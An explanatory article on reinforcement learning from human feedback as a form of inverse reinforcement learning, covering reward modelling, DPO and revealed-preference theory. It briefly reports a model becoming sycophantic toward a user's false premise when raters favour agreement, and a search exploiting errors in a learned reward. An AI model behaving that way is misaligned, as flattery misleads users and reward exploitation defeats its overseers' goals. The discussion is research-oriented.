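# Reinforcement learning from human feedback as inverse reinforcement learning, and what reward models inherit from people

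## The two methods: learning from human feedback and inferring goals from behaviour

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system, today usually a language model, toward behaviour that people prefer but nobody can write down as a formula. People compare the system's outputs, and developers train a second network to predict their judgements. Developers then train the system further to raise the score the second network gives its outputs. OpenAI trained ChatGPT this way. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the older idea of inferring from an agent's behaviour the goal that would explain it.

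Both methods derive a numerical goal from something people do. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on how developers train language models, Lambert (2026) writes that the two share a high-level problem statement but differ so much in implementation and focus that people often treat them as separate areas of study. Judging whether this separation is justified requires knowing how each method works, which takes some vocabulary from reinforcement learning.

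### Decisions, rewards and text

Reinforcement learning usually models an agent's situation as a Markov decision process. The process has a set of states $s$, a set of actions $a$, and a transition rule that gives the probability of each next state once the agent has acted. A reward function $r(s,a)$ assigns a number to each action in each state. The agent's policy, $\pi(a \mid s)$, is the rule by which it chooses: for every state, a probability for every action. Training looks for the policy with the largest expected total reward,

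$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t \gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t)\right],$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, at most 1, makes later rewards count for less when it is below 1.

Some tasks have a built-in reward. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) uses the example of chess, where a win is worth 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0. Given these rewards, a program can reach superhuman strength by playing against itself, but most of what people want from a machine has no such score.

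Text generation fits the same mould except in one place. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, set out the correspondence:

- The state is the text so far, meaning the user's prompt plus whatever the model has already written.
- The action is the next token, a word or piece of a word.
- The transition appends that token to the text. There is no chance in it, and the rule is fully known.
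- The policy is the language model itself, which outputs a probability for every possible next token.
- The reward is missing.

In their illustration, the state starts as "The color of the sky", the model adds "is" and then "blue", and the episode ends. Nothing in this process gives "blue" a higher reward than "green". Someone has to supply the reward from outside, and for most requests the only data available is what people say and choose.

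RLHF usually treats the prompt $x$ as the state and the entire response $y$ as a single action. The response receives one reward, $r(x,y)$, so discounting is unnecessary. The probability of the response, $\pi(y \mid x)$, is the product of its token probabilities.

Suppose a user writes that they have a cold and need antibiotics to kill the virus, and asks how to request them from a doctor. Antibiotics do not act on viruses. One response, the correction, explains this and suggests what might help instead. Another, the agreement, accepts the premise and drafts a polite request. Anyone who knows the medicine can see that the correction serves the user better. Turning that judgement into a number is difficult, both for this prompt and for all the prompts that no expert will read.

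### Inferring a reward from behaviour

Writing a reward function by hand is hard even for familiar tasks. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave the example of highway driving, where a driver weighs following distance, speed, distance from the curb, a slight preference for the middle lane and other factors. They wrote that they could drive competently but did not believe they could state the weights. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers the weights from the driving. Stuart Russell introduced the problem in 1998, according to *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024). Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, formulated it for Markov decision processes as finding a reward function that observed, optimal behaviour optimises. They found a problem that persists in the field,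 which is that many reward functions make the same policy optimal. One of these is a reward of zero everywhere, under which all policies are equally good. Ng and Russell proposed heuristics for choosing among reward functions, such as preferring the one that best separates the observed policy from other policies.

Abbeel and Ng showed how to nearly match an expert's performance without resolving the ambiguity. They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as whether the car has just hit another one. Their algorithm repeatedly looks for weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin, then computes the best policy for those weights. It stops when the margin is negligible. Some mixture of the policies found then has almost the same expected feature totals as the expert, so it performs almost as well under any weights, including the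 true ones, even if the algorithm never finds those. The guarantee covers performance only in the setting where the expert acted, and does not establish what the expert wanted.

Real demonstrators also make mistakes, and Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, built this into the model. Many probability distributions over paths reproduce the expert's feature totals. They chose the one with maximum entropy, the distribution that expresses no preference beyond what the totals require. Where actions have certain outcomes, as on a road map (and in text), the probability of a path $\zeta$ comes out as

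$$P(\zeta) = \frac{\exp(\text{reward}(\zeta))}{Z},$$

with $Z$ a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Paths with equal reward are equally likely, and better paths are exponentially more likely. Ziebart and colleagues recorded over 100,000 miles of driving by 25 taxi drivers around Pittsburgh, threw out the trips that were too short, too circular or too noisy, and fitted the weights to a fifth of those that remained. On trips held back for testing, the model's likeliest route shared 79% of its distance with the driver's actual route, against 72% for a model that simply predicted the fastest one. The approach has since grown a great deal. Rawat and Rust name as the largest published application a Google Maps model with 360 million parameters, which its developers fitted to 110 million trips.

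### From comparisons to a trained policy

Inferring goals from behaviour requires someone who can demonstrate the task. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, wanted to train behaviour that people can recognise but not necessarily perform, such as the movements of a simulated robot with many joints and a non-human body. They showed contractors pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and asked which was better. Contractors took three to five seconds on average to answer. The system fitted a reward function to their answers while training a policy on the current estimate of that reward. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about an hour of human time, and the contractors gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment.

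Several groups applied the method to language models, at first for narrow tasks such as summarising. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used the version that became standard to turn OpenAI's GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a model that follows general instructions.

RLHF starts with demonstrations. A model pretrained only on web text continues the text it is given, so it may answer a question with more questions. Ouyang and colleagues hired 40 contractors to write examples of good responses, then trained GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts to reproduce such responses token by token. This step, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), is imitation and uses no reward. The resulting model is the base policy, $\pi_{\text{base}}$, the starting point for the later optimisation.

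Next, the model produces several responses to one prompt and a contractor ranks them. A ranking of four responses contains six pairwise comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues gathered rankings for about 33,000 prompts, and most of the ranked responses came from the supervised model. Lambert points out that a comparison, unlike a demonstration, also shows the kind of response to avoid.

The reward model is usually a language model with its output layer changed, so that it returns one number $r_\theta(x,y)$ for a prompt and a response, where $\theta$ stands for the network's adjustable weights. To connect that number to the rankings, developers assume the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 formula for paired comparisons:

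$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_1) - r_\theta(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Christiano and colleagues liken it to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' points predicts how often one beats the other. (The formula is a special case of Boltzmann rationality, an assumption about noisy choice that also covers demonstrations.) Training then adjusts $\theta$ to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which means minimising

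$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w) - r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big],$$

where $y_w$ is the response the rater preferred and $y_l$ the other one.

If the reward model scores the correction 2 points above the agreement for the antibiotics prompt, it predicts that a rater will prefer the correction 88% of the time. A rater who prefers the correction adds 0.13 to the loss, and one who prefers the agreement adds 2.13. Over many raters, the loss for this pair is smallest when the score difference equals the log-odds of raters choosing the correction. If 70% choose it, that difference is $\log(0.7/0.3)$, or about 0.85. The loss depends only on the difference, so adding the same constant to both scores doesn't change it.

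The loss also contains no term for a rater's reasons. A rater who picks the response that agrees with the user because they share the user's mistake, one who likes its friendly tone and one who clicks at random all contribute the same quantity. Christiano and colleagues allowed for random clicks by assuming a 10% chance that an answer was pure noise, but this does not correct for systematic leanings. If raters favour agreement often enough, the fitted reward will be higher for agreement, and optimisation can make the model sycophantic, or prone to agree with users even when they are wrong.

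What remains is to train the policy against the reward model. Developers do not simply maximise the score. The reward model has been through training on a limited range of responses, and far outside that range a high score may mean very little. The usual objective therefore charges the policy for moving away from where it started:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \frac{1}{\eta}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}\big).$$

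The second term uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of $\log\big(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)\big)$ over responses from the new policy. It is zero when the two policies are identical and positive otherwise. A larger optimisation strength $\eta$ reduces the penalty for moving away from the base policy.

This problem has an exact solution. Define

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\big(\eta\, r(x,y)\big)}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\big(\eta\, r(x,y)\big).$$

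Substituting this into the objective and collecting terms gives

$$J(\pi) = \frac{1}{\eta}\Big[\log Z(x) - \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*\big)\Big].$$

The policy appears only in the divergence, which reaches its minimum of zero when $\pi = \pi^*$. So the best policy is proportional to $\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)\exp(\eta\, r(x,y))$, which is the base policy with each response reweighted by the exponential of $\eta$ times its reward. It has the same form as the path distribution of Ziebart and colleagues, with the base policy as an extra factor.

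When two responses are compared, $Z(x)$ cancels, so the odds between them are the base odds times $\exp(\eta\,\Delta r)$, where $\Delta r$ is the difference in reward. Suppose the base policy produces the agreement three times as often as the correction, and the reward model scores the correction 2 points higher. Counting only these two responses, the correction's share starts at 25% and rises to 48% at $\eta = 0.5$, 71% at $\eta = 1$ and 95% at $\eta = 2$. If the reward model scored the agreement higher instead, the correction's share would fall toward zero as $\eta$ increased.

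Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ for a real model, since the sum runs over every possible response. Ouyang and colleagues instead approached the optimum with proximal policy optimization (PPO), which samples responses, scores them with the reward model and shifts the policy a little toward those that scored well. This stage used 31,000 prompts and no new human labels. Contractors preferred the output of the largest InstructGPT to that of the equally large GPT-3 about 85% of the time, and they preferred even a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. The model still sometimes responded as if a false premise in an instruction were true, and the antibiotics prompt contains such a premise. Ouyang and colleagues said they had captured the preferences of a specific group, mostly their contractors and themselves, "rather than any broader notion of 'human values'".

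### Human feedback beside other rewards

In early 2023, most of the interest in post-training, the work developers do on a model after pretraining, was in RLHF. By November 2026, Lambert describes it as one component among several. The biggest addition is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program, rather than a model of human preferences, checks the result, such as a mathematical answer or a piece of code. Reinforcement learning now uses a growing share of the computing power behind leading models, much of it on tasks of this kind. Developers often combine the two kinds of reward. The last stage of training for DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model, used checked answers for reasoning problems and preference reward models for general requests. Lambert also describes a shift from human to synthetic data, with language models supplying feedback that people used to give,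 sometimes against a rubric specific to the prompt. This does not necessarily remove human leanings from the reward, since an AI judge that was itself trained with RLHF can pass on whatever its own raters favoured. Lambert sees a role for preference training where no checker exists, in style and in subtle preferences that are hard to quantify. How to tell a user that they are wrong about antibiotics is one example.

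## One model of choice that covers both comparisons and demonstrations

The case for calling RLHF a form of IRL starts from the observation that a rater and a taxi driver each choose one option from several, and that their choices are evidence of what they value. The rater chooses between two responses, and the driver picks from all the routes across Pittsburgh. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) built a general model of reward learning on this observation in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*. They had robots in mind, but the mathematics applies equally well to text.

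### Options, groundings and noisy choices

Jeon and colleagues describe a piece of feedback by the set of options $\mathcal{C}$ that the person chose from and a grounding function $\psi$ that maps each option to a behaviour of the machine. The grounding is necessary because a reward function scores behaviour. It has no score for a sentence or the press of a button until someone works out what the machine would do as a result. The person then chooses option $c$ with probability

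$$P(c \mid r, \mathcal{C}) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta\, r(\psi(c))\big)}{\sum_{c' \in \mathcal{C}} \exp\big(\beta\, r(\psi(c'))\big)}.$$

This assumption is Boltzmann rationality. The consistency coefficient $\beta$ sets how reliably choices follow the reward: at $\beta = 0$ the person picks at random, and as $\beta$ grows the best option takes nearly all the probability. (Only the product of $\beta$ and $r$ matters, so a consistent person with small rewards and an erratic one with large rewards can make identical choices.)

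The model also covers feedback that doesn't look like a choice. Someone who switches a robot off could have left it alone. Jeon and colleagues treat switching it off as choosing a trajectory where the robot stops and stays put, and doing nothing as choosing the trajectory it was about to complete. Switching it off therefore expresses a preference for stopping over carrying on. An instruction to avoid the rug is a choice among all the things the person might have said. A pristine carpet is also evidence of what people prefer, because they must have taken care not to walk on it.

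Jeon and colleagues derive choice probabilities that are exponential in the reward. They start from a person who settles for good enough, and whose choices fall short of the best available reward by some amount $\epsilon$ on average. Many distributions fit that description. The one with maximum entropy, which adds no further assumptions, is the Boltzmann distribution, and a larger $\epsilon$ means a smaller $\beta$. In economists' discrete choice models, each option's reward comes with a random shock that only the person can see, and the person takes the option with the highest total. If the shocks follow a Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve, the choice probabilities are again exponential in the reward. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) treats maximum-entropy IRL and the economists' multi-step choice models as the same model, and Rawat and Rust call a later version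 of Ziebart's method "nearly isomorphic" to those economic models.

The two accounts explain the noise differently. Suppose a rater picks a response that agrees with the user's mistake about antibiotics, although the fitted reward is higher for one that corrects it. In Jeon and colleagues' account, the rater fell short of the best choice, while in the economists' account, the rater chose what they liked best for a reason the observer can't see. Both accounts give the same probabilities, so we can't tell from the choices alone which is right.

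Comparisons and demonstrations are the simplest cases of the formula, since each option is already a behaviour and needs no grounding. With two responses as the options, the sum has two terms, and dividing through by the numerator gives

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1+\exp\big(-\beta\,[r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)]\big)} = \sigma\big(\beta\,[r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)]\big).$$

At $\beta = 1$ this is the Bradley–Terry model that developers use to fit reward models. The equation for maximum-entropy IRL differs only in having a longer list of options, which contains every trajectory the person could have demonstrated. The denominator then sums over all these trajectories and is the constant $Z$ in the path distribution of Ziebart and colleagues.

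Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, reached the same conclusion starting from rankings. They used the Plackett–Luce model, which treats a ranking as a chain of Boltzmann choices: the best of $K$ options, then the best of those left, and so on. With $K = 2$, this is the Bradley–Terry model. When the options are all possible trajectories and only the top choice is recorded, it is maximum-entropy IRL, provided that actions have deterministic outcomes, as they do in text. (When outcomes are random, the simple path formula favours risky actions, and the later version of Ziebart's method corrects for this.) Zhu and colleagues assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and bounded the error in the estimated weights for both comparisons and demonstrations. Both bounds shrink with more data, but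 the IRL bound grows with the number of possible trajectories, which is astronomical for text. They suggest that splitting each demonstration into pairwise comparisons could tighten it.

### Three responses and two kinds of data

Suppose the antibiotics prompt has only three possible responses. The correction has reward 2, an evasive reply that tells the user to ask their doctor has reward 1, and the agreement has reward 0. With $\beta = 1$, the formula gives these probabilities:

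| Response | Reward | Rater picks it over the evasion | Rater picks it over the agreement | Demonstrator writes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correction | 2 | 73% | 88% | 67% |
| Evasion | 1 | – | 73% | 24% |
| Agreement | 0 | 27% | – | 9% |

A rater picks the correction over the agreement with odds of 88 to 12, and a demonstrator writes the two in a ratio of 67 to 9. The logarithm of each ratio is about 2. The ratios match because, under Boltzmann rationality, adding options lowers the probability of every existing option by the same factor. Given unlimited data from people who fit the model, a developer with only comparisons would therefore infer the same differences in reward as a developer with only demonstrations, which is the strongest argument for identifying RLHF with inverse reinforcement learning.

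Data are limited in practice, so it matters which kind a developer has. A demonstration is evidence that one response is better than every alternative, whereas a comparison covers only one pair. But demonstrators rarely write bad responses, so demonstrations show little about how bad responses rank. If a fourth response invents a dosage and has reward −5, a demonstrator would write it about once in 1,650 attempts. A developer can instead ask raters to compare it with another bad response. If that response has reward −4, raters reject the invented dosage 73% of the time, and a few dozen comparisons give a rough estimate of the difference in reward.

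Simulations support this. Jeon and colleagues let an algorithm ask for either kind of feedback in small grid worlds. Demonstrations were more useful at first, when the algorithm knew little about the reward, and comparisons were more useful later, for fine-tuning. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) used the same model of choice. Demonstrations left the smallest range of possible rewards with five queries of each kind, but comparisons did with unlimited feedback.

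That last result differs from the table, where unlimited demonstrations are as good as unlimited comparisons, because it assumes a different $\beta$. Both simulations used perfectly consistent people, who always write the correction. Their comparisons can rank all three responses, but their demonstrations show only that the correction is best, not whether the evasion beats the agreement. The demonstrator in the table reveals the rest of the ranking only by making mistakes at the rates the model predicts. Real people do make mistakes, but whether they make them at those rates is an empirical question, and a reward inferred from demonstrations depends heavily on the answer.

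A person giving a demonstration also chooses from a set of options, but unlike in a comparison, the options aren't displayed. Jeon and colleagues count this as both a strength, because the person can search a space too large to display, and a risk, because the researcher may be wrong about what was in it. For example, a contractor who believes that antibiotics kill viruses won't think of writing a response that corrects this mistake. An algorithm that assumes they chose among all possible responses will infer that the correction has a low reward.

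### Direct preference optimisation

The sum over all possible responses also makes the optimal RLHF policy impossible to compute directly. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found that the sum cancels there too when two responses are compared. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) fits the policy to the comparisons in a single step, and its derivation is the clearest link between RLHF and inferring a reward from a policy.

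It begins with the closed-form optimum, $\pi^*(y\mid x) = \pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)\exp(\eta\, r(x,y))/Z(x)$. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \frac{1}{\eta}\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)} + \frac{1}{\eta}\log Z(x).$$

The last term is the one that nobody can compute, but it depends on the prompt alone. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference in reward between two responses to the same prompt, so the term appears twice with opposite signs and cancels:

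$$r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l) = \frac{1}{\eta}\log\frac{\pi^*(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y_w\mid x)} - \frac{1}{\eta}\log\frac{\pi^*(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y_l\mid x)}.$$

What remains is to put this difference into the reward model's loss and replace the unknown $\pi^*$ with a language model $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ now stands for the weights of the policy itself:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)}\left[\log \sigma\left(\frac{1}{\eta}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y_w\mid x)} - \frac{1}{\eta}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right].$$

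Everything in this loss is easy to compute, since a language model can report the probability of any given response. Training needs no separate reward model and no sampling. (The original paper writes $\beta$ for $1/\eta$, which has nothing to do with the consistency of raters.)

In the earlier example, the correction had a reward of 2 and the agreement a reward of 0, and optimisation at $\eta = 1$ raised the correction's share from 25% to 71%. Someone who saw only the policies before and after optimisation could recover the difference in reward by taking the logarithm of each response's new share divided by its old share. The logarithm of 71/25 is about 1.05 and the logarithm of 29/75 is about −0.95, so the difference is 2, as it should be. They could not recover the rewards themselves, because each value is below the true reward by $\log Z(x)$, about 0.95 here, which the two policies alone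 do not determine.

DPO is therefore still reward learning. Lambert says people often misunderstand this, and describes DPO as "learning a reward model at its core". The log-ratio $\frac{1}{\eta}\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{base}})$ is the reward model, and Rafailov and colleagues proved that, under mild assumptions, it can represent every reward that the Bradley–Terry model can tell apart. This implicit reward also determines how much weight each pair gets in the update. A pair that it already orders correctly by 2 points gets a weight of 0.12, and a pair that it orders wrongly by 2 points gets 0.88. Without this weighting, the language model could degenerate. In experiments with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO matched or beat PPO-based RLHF on summarisation and single-turn dialogue.

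People describe DPO as IRL because the equation for $r$ takes a policy and gives a reward for which that policy is best, which is the reverse of reinforcement learning. *Inverse Preference Learning* (2023), which appeared at about the same time, explains how its more general method relates to DPO. That method recovers rewards in problems with many steps, where the value of an action includes later rewards, so finding the immediate reward means subtracting the value of the next state. DPO treats the whole response as one action that ends the episode, a setting usually called a contextual bandit. Since there is no next state to subtract, the general method reduces to DPO.

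DPO is thus IRL for a single-step decision, but the policy that the equation inverts is the language model's own. Ziebart and colleagues inferred a reward from drivers' behaviour, whereas DPO's data are raters' choices. Training searches for the policy whose implied reward best explains those choices.

*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) uses the label "one-step IRL" in a related sense, for a Boltzmann model that infers how much an agent values each state from its actions, comparing actions only by the state that immediately follows. In that work, researchers want to infer the language model's preferences.

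### From whole responses to tokens

A language model writes one token at a time, so treating a response as a single action ignores most of the decisions in it. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, derived DPO again with each token as an action. The derivation needs two standard quantities. The value $V^*(s)$ is the most that the model can expect to collect from the text $s$ onwards, counting both rewards and the penalty for leaving the base policy. The Q-function $Q^*(s,a)$ is the same total given that the next token is $a$. For the optimal policy, the log-ratio at each token satisfies

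$$\frac{1}{\eta}\log\frac{\pi^*(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(a_t\mid s_t)} = r(s_t,a_t) + V^*(s_{t+1}) - V^*(s_t).$$

Adding this up over a response, each intermediate value appears once with a plus and once with a minus. The value after the last token is zero, which leaves

$$\sum_t r(s_t,a_t) = V^*(s_0) + \sum_t \frac{1}{\eta}\log\frac{\pi^*(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(a_t\mid s_t)}.$$

When two responses to the same prompt are compared, $V^*(s_0)$ cancels, just as $Z(x)$ did, because both responses start from the same state. (In fact, $V^*(s_0) = \frac{1}{\eta}\log Z(x)$.) The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so the resulting loss is again the DPO loss. The identification with IRL therefore doesn't depend on treating text generation as a one-step problem.

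The paper also concludes that a language model's logits, the raw scores from which it computes token probabilities, are always the optimal Q-function for some reward. This holds for any logits, including those of an untrained network, so it provides a way to derive a reward from a model's logits but is not evidence that the model pursues a goal.

Some evidence supports the token-level reading. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues used DPO to train a model with 2.8 billion parameters on comparisons of whole summaries of Reddit posts. In one post, a job applicant had received an offer of 38k for an entry-level position. The researchers changed the summary to say 250k and a management position, then computed the log-ratio for every token. The altered statements stood out, while the other tokens kept similar values, even though no rater had marked individual words as wrong. These were a few hand-picked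 examples, and the log-ratio at a token mixes the reward for that token with the change in expected future reward, so it shows where a response goes wrong but doesn't isolate the immediate reward.

They also tested the claim by search. If log-probabilities under the DPO policy track reward, searching for more probable summaries should find better ones. Keeping five partial summaries during the search instead of one raised the rate at which GPT-4 preferred the result to the human-chosen summary by 10–15%. Keeping more than five made the summaries much longer and worse, a sign that the search had begun to exploit errors in the implicit reward.

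### Why infer a reward at all

Sun and van der Schaar write that both RLHF and DPO "can be viewed as IRL methods", because both infer preferences or objectives from human feedback. Cai, Yuan and colleagues (2025) make a similar claim in *Approximated Variational Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Alignment*, and criticize both methods for modeling only differences in reward. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) cites the DPO paper as inverse reinforcement learning, alongside papers by Ng and Russell and by Ziebart and colleagues.

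Some researchers who accept the shared mathematics use the label "IRL" more narrowly. Jeon and colleagues keep it for demonstrations and treat comparisons as another member of the same family. Even Sun and van der Schaar's own table of problem settings has separate rows for IRL and preference-based learning. The common model of choice holds under either usage, but it remains open whether judging a response counts as behaviour in the sense IRL requires.

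Sun and van der Schaar also ask why developers should infer a reward when they could train on demonstrations directly. Supervised fine-tuning is what roboticists call behaviour cloning, and it has a known weakness. A cloned policy learns from the situations its demonstrator got into, so one mistake takes it somewhere the demonstrations don't cover, where more mistakes are likely. If the policy errs at a rate $\varepsilon$ in familiar situations, the guaranteed limit on its mistakes over $T$ steps grows with $T^2\varepsilon$. If an expert corrects it in the situations it gets into, the limit grows only with $T\varepsilon$. For 500 tokens and an error rate of one in 10,000, the two terms are 25 and 0.05. Raters in RLHF judge text that the model wrote, which addresses the same weakness, but the theorem behind the second limit requires an expert to supply the right token at each step, which raters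 don't do.

Their most persuasive reason is that people can judge things they could not produce themselves, which is also why Christiano and colleagues used comparisons. Comparisons are therefore easier to collect in large numbers, and a model that learns from them can outperform the people who wrote its demonstrations.

They also argue that a reward helps a model generalise in mathematics, where imitation tends to improve accuracy on familiar types of question without producing reliable reasoning. Their main example, DeepSeek R1, learned to reason by having its answers checked, so it supports training on a reward but provides little evidence about inferring one from people.

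Finally, a reward model remains useful after training. A developer can sample several responses to a prompt and return the one that scores highest (best-of-N), or discard those that score too low. Demonstrations alone provide no such score. Sun and van der Schaar compare this use of a reward model to Go, where programs reached superhuman strength by searching through possible moves during play, guided by a learned estimate of each position's value.

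## Where learning from comparisons differs from inverse reinforcement learning

Researchers disagree about whether RLHF is a form of IRL. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, derive reward modelling as the special case of IRL in which a person chooses between only two actions. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, the companion to Rawat and Rust's survey, writes that RLHF is "not an inverse problem in the IRL sense", because its goal is not to explain observed behaviour. Both sides accept the formula but disagree about what raters are doing when they compare two responses, and what developers want from the result.

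### Raters judge what a machine has done

A bad route wastes a taxi driver's time and fuel, so the route a driver chooses is evidence of what the driver values. By contrast, a rater who compares two answers about antibiotics isn't sick and won't follow either answer. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that developers often pay raters by the example, which gives them a reason to cut corners. In its narrow sense, IRL assumes that the observed person acts almost optimally for their own reward. If we applied that assumption literally to a rater's clicks, we might infer that the rater wants to finish early.

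People who define IRL narrowly treat it as one kind of value learning, the broad class of methods that learn a reward from people. Under that definition, inferring a driver's priorities from their driving is IRL, but fitting a score to people's judgments of machine-written summaries is another kind of value learning, because the summaries are the machine's behaviour and the raters only assess them. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists the two separately for this reason. *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025) makes the same distinction but still recommends using IRL to analyse RLHF. Rawat adds that developers elicit feedback instead of observing it, so the data depend on whom a platform hires and how honestly those people answer.

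These differences don't clearly place RLHF outside IRL. In *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning*, Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis (2011) framed IRL as preference elicitation, the economists' term for working out what someone wants by querying them. They also relaxed the assumption of near-optimal behaviour, and their method recovered an agent's preferences accurately even when the agent acted on them poorly. Christiano and colleagues wrote that their work on comparisons could count as an instance of cooperative IRL, a game in which a human and a robot both try to maximise the human's reward. In their version, the human can only state preferences.

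The remaining difference is motive. The general model of choice treats a rater's click as if the rater were choosing what the machine will do. A conscientious rater may well choose that way, but nothing in the rater's situation guarantees it, whereas a driver has to take the destination into account to get there.

### The root in revealed preference theory

Casper and colleagues trace RLHF back to revealed preference theory, the branch of economics that infers people's goals from their choices. Paul Samuelson started it in 1938 with a consistency condition on shoppers. Someone who buys bundle A when they could have afforded B should not, on another day, buy B when they could have afforded A. In 1967 Sydney Afriat proved that a well-behaved utility function can explain a finite set of purchases exactly when those purchases satisfy a stronger condition of this kind, which rules out cycles.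 *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) calls the theory similar in spirit to IRL, although economists who study revealed preference have rarely used IRL.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) describes two steps in revealed preference theory, first testing whether the data are consistent with maximising any utility, then estimating the utilities that would explain them. Standard RLHF skips the test, and fitting a reward model with the Bradley–Terry loss produces scores whatever the data. Suppose 70% of raters prefer response A to B, 70% prefer B to C, and 70% prefer C to A, with equally many comparisons of each pair. No reward can produce that cycle. The fitted model gives all three responses the same score and predicts 50% for every pair, as it would if raters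 clicked at random.

Lambert takes another distinction from the economist Amartya Sen, between choice ("what do I want?") and preference ("is X better than Y?"). Shoppers make choices when they buy things, but raters are asked for preferences. Preferences can still be good evidence, and a comparison could show what a smoker thinks is good better than the smoker's purchases do. But economists usually justify relying on choices by arguing that people who choose for themselves have a stake in choosing well, and a developer can't use that argument for raters' comparisons.

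### Comparisons turn planning into classification

Many IRL algorithms have to plan. Bayesian IRL, a widely used version, applies Boltzmann rationality to each action, with probabilities proportional to $\exp(\beta\,Q^*(s,a))$. (In this section, $Q^*$ and $V^*$ count only reward, with no penalty for leaving a base policy.) To check each candidate reward against the data, the algorithm must find $Q^*$ for that reward, which means solving a whole reinforcement learning problem. Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, note that in tasks with visual input each solution can take hours or days.

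They used rankings of demonstrations and the Bradley–Terry model instead. The probability of a ranking depends only on the total reward of each trajectory, so the algorithm can add up rewards without planning. Once a pretrained network had reduced each screen of an Atari game to a small set of features, the method could sample 100,000 plausible reward functions in five minutes on a laptop. Brown, Goo and colleagues had already made the general point in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (2019) that reward learning from rankings is binary classification and needs no access to the environment.

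This difference is large in robotics and games but much smaller for a single chatbot response, because there was little planning to remove. If the response is the whole episode, there is no later state to plan for, so $Q^*$ is the reward. IRL still needs a lot of computation to sum over every response the person could have written.

Zeng and colleagues describe a way to avoid that sum. Their algorithm trains a reward model to score each demonstrated response above one generated by the current policy, trains the policy on the new scores, and repeats. They say it differs from RLHF in two ways. It alternates between fitting the reward and optimising the policy, whereas RLHF does these in two separate stages. It also always treats the demonstration as the better response, whereas RLHF asks a person which response is better.

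Their argument that RLHF is a special case of IRL holds only if the base policy is uniform, meaning that whoever is choosing has no prior lean toward either response. They start from the optimal policy and calculate how often it would produce one response, given that it produces one of the two. The result includes the base policy's leanings, so it matches Bradley–Terry only when there are none. In the running example at $\eta = 1$, the correction wins 71% of the time, against 88% under Bradley–Terry. Assuming no prior lean is reasonable for a rater with both responses on the screen, but less so for a person writing from scratch.

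### Doing better than the demonstrator

Brown and Goo's group describe existing IRL's inability to significantly outperform the demonstrator as a critical flaw. If an algorithm finds a reward under which the demonstrations are nearly optimal, a policy trained on that reward will behave much like the demonstrator. Their method, T-REX, instead looks for a reward that explains why some demonstrations rank above others. Any two demonstrations of unequal rank also rule out a reward of zero everywhere, which is an old problem in IRL.

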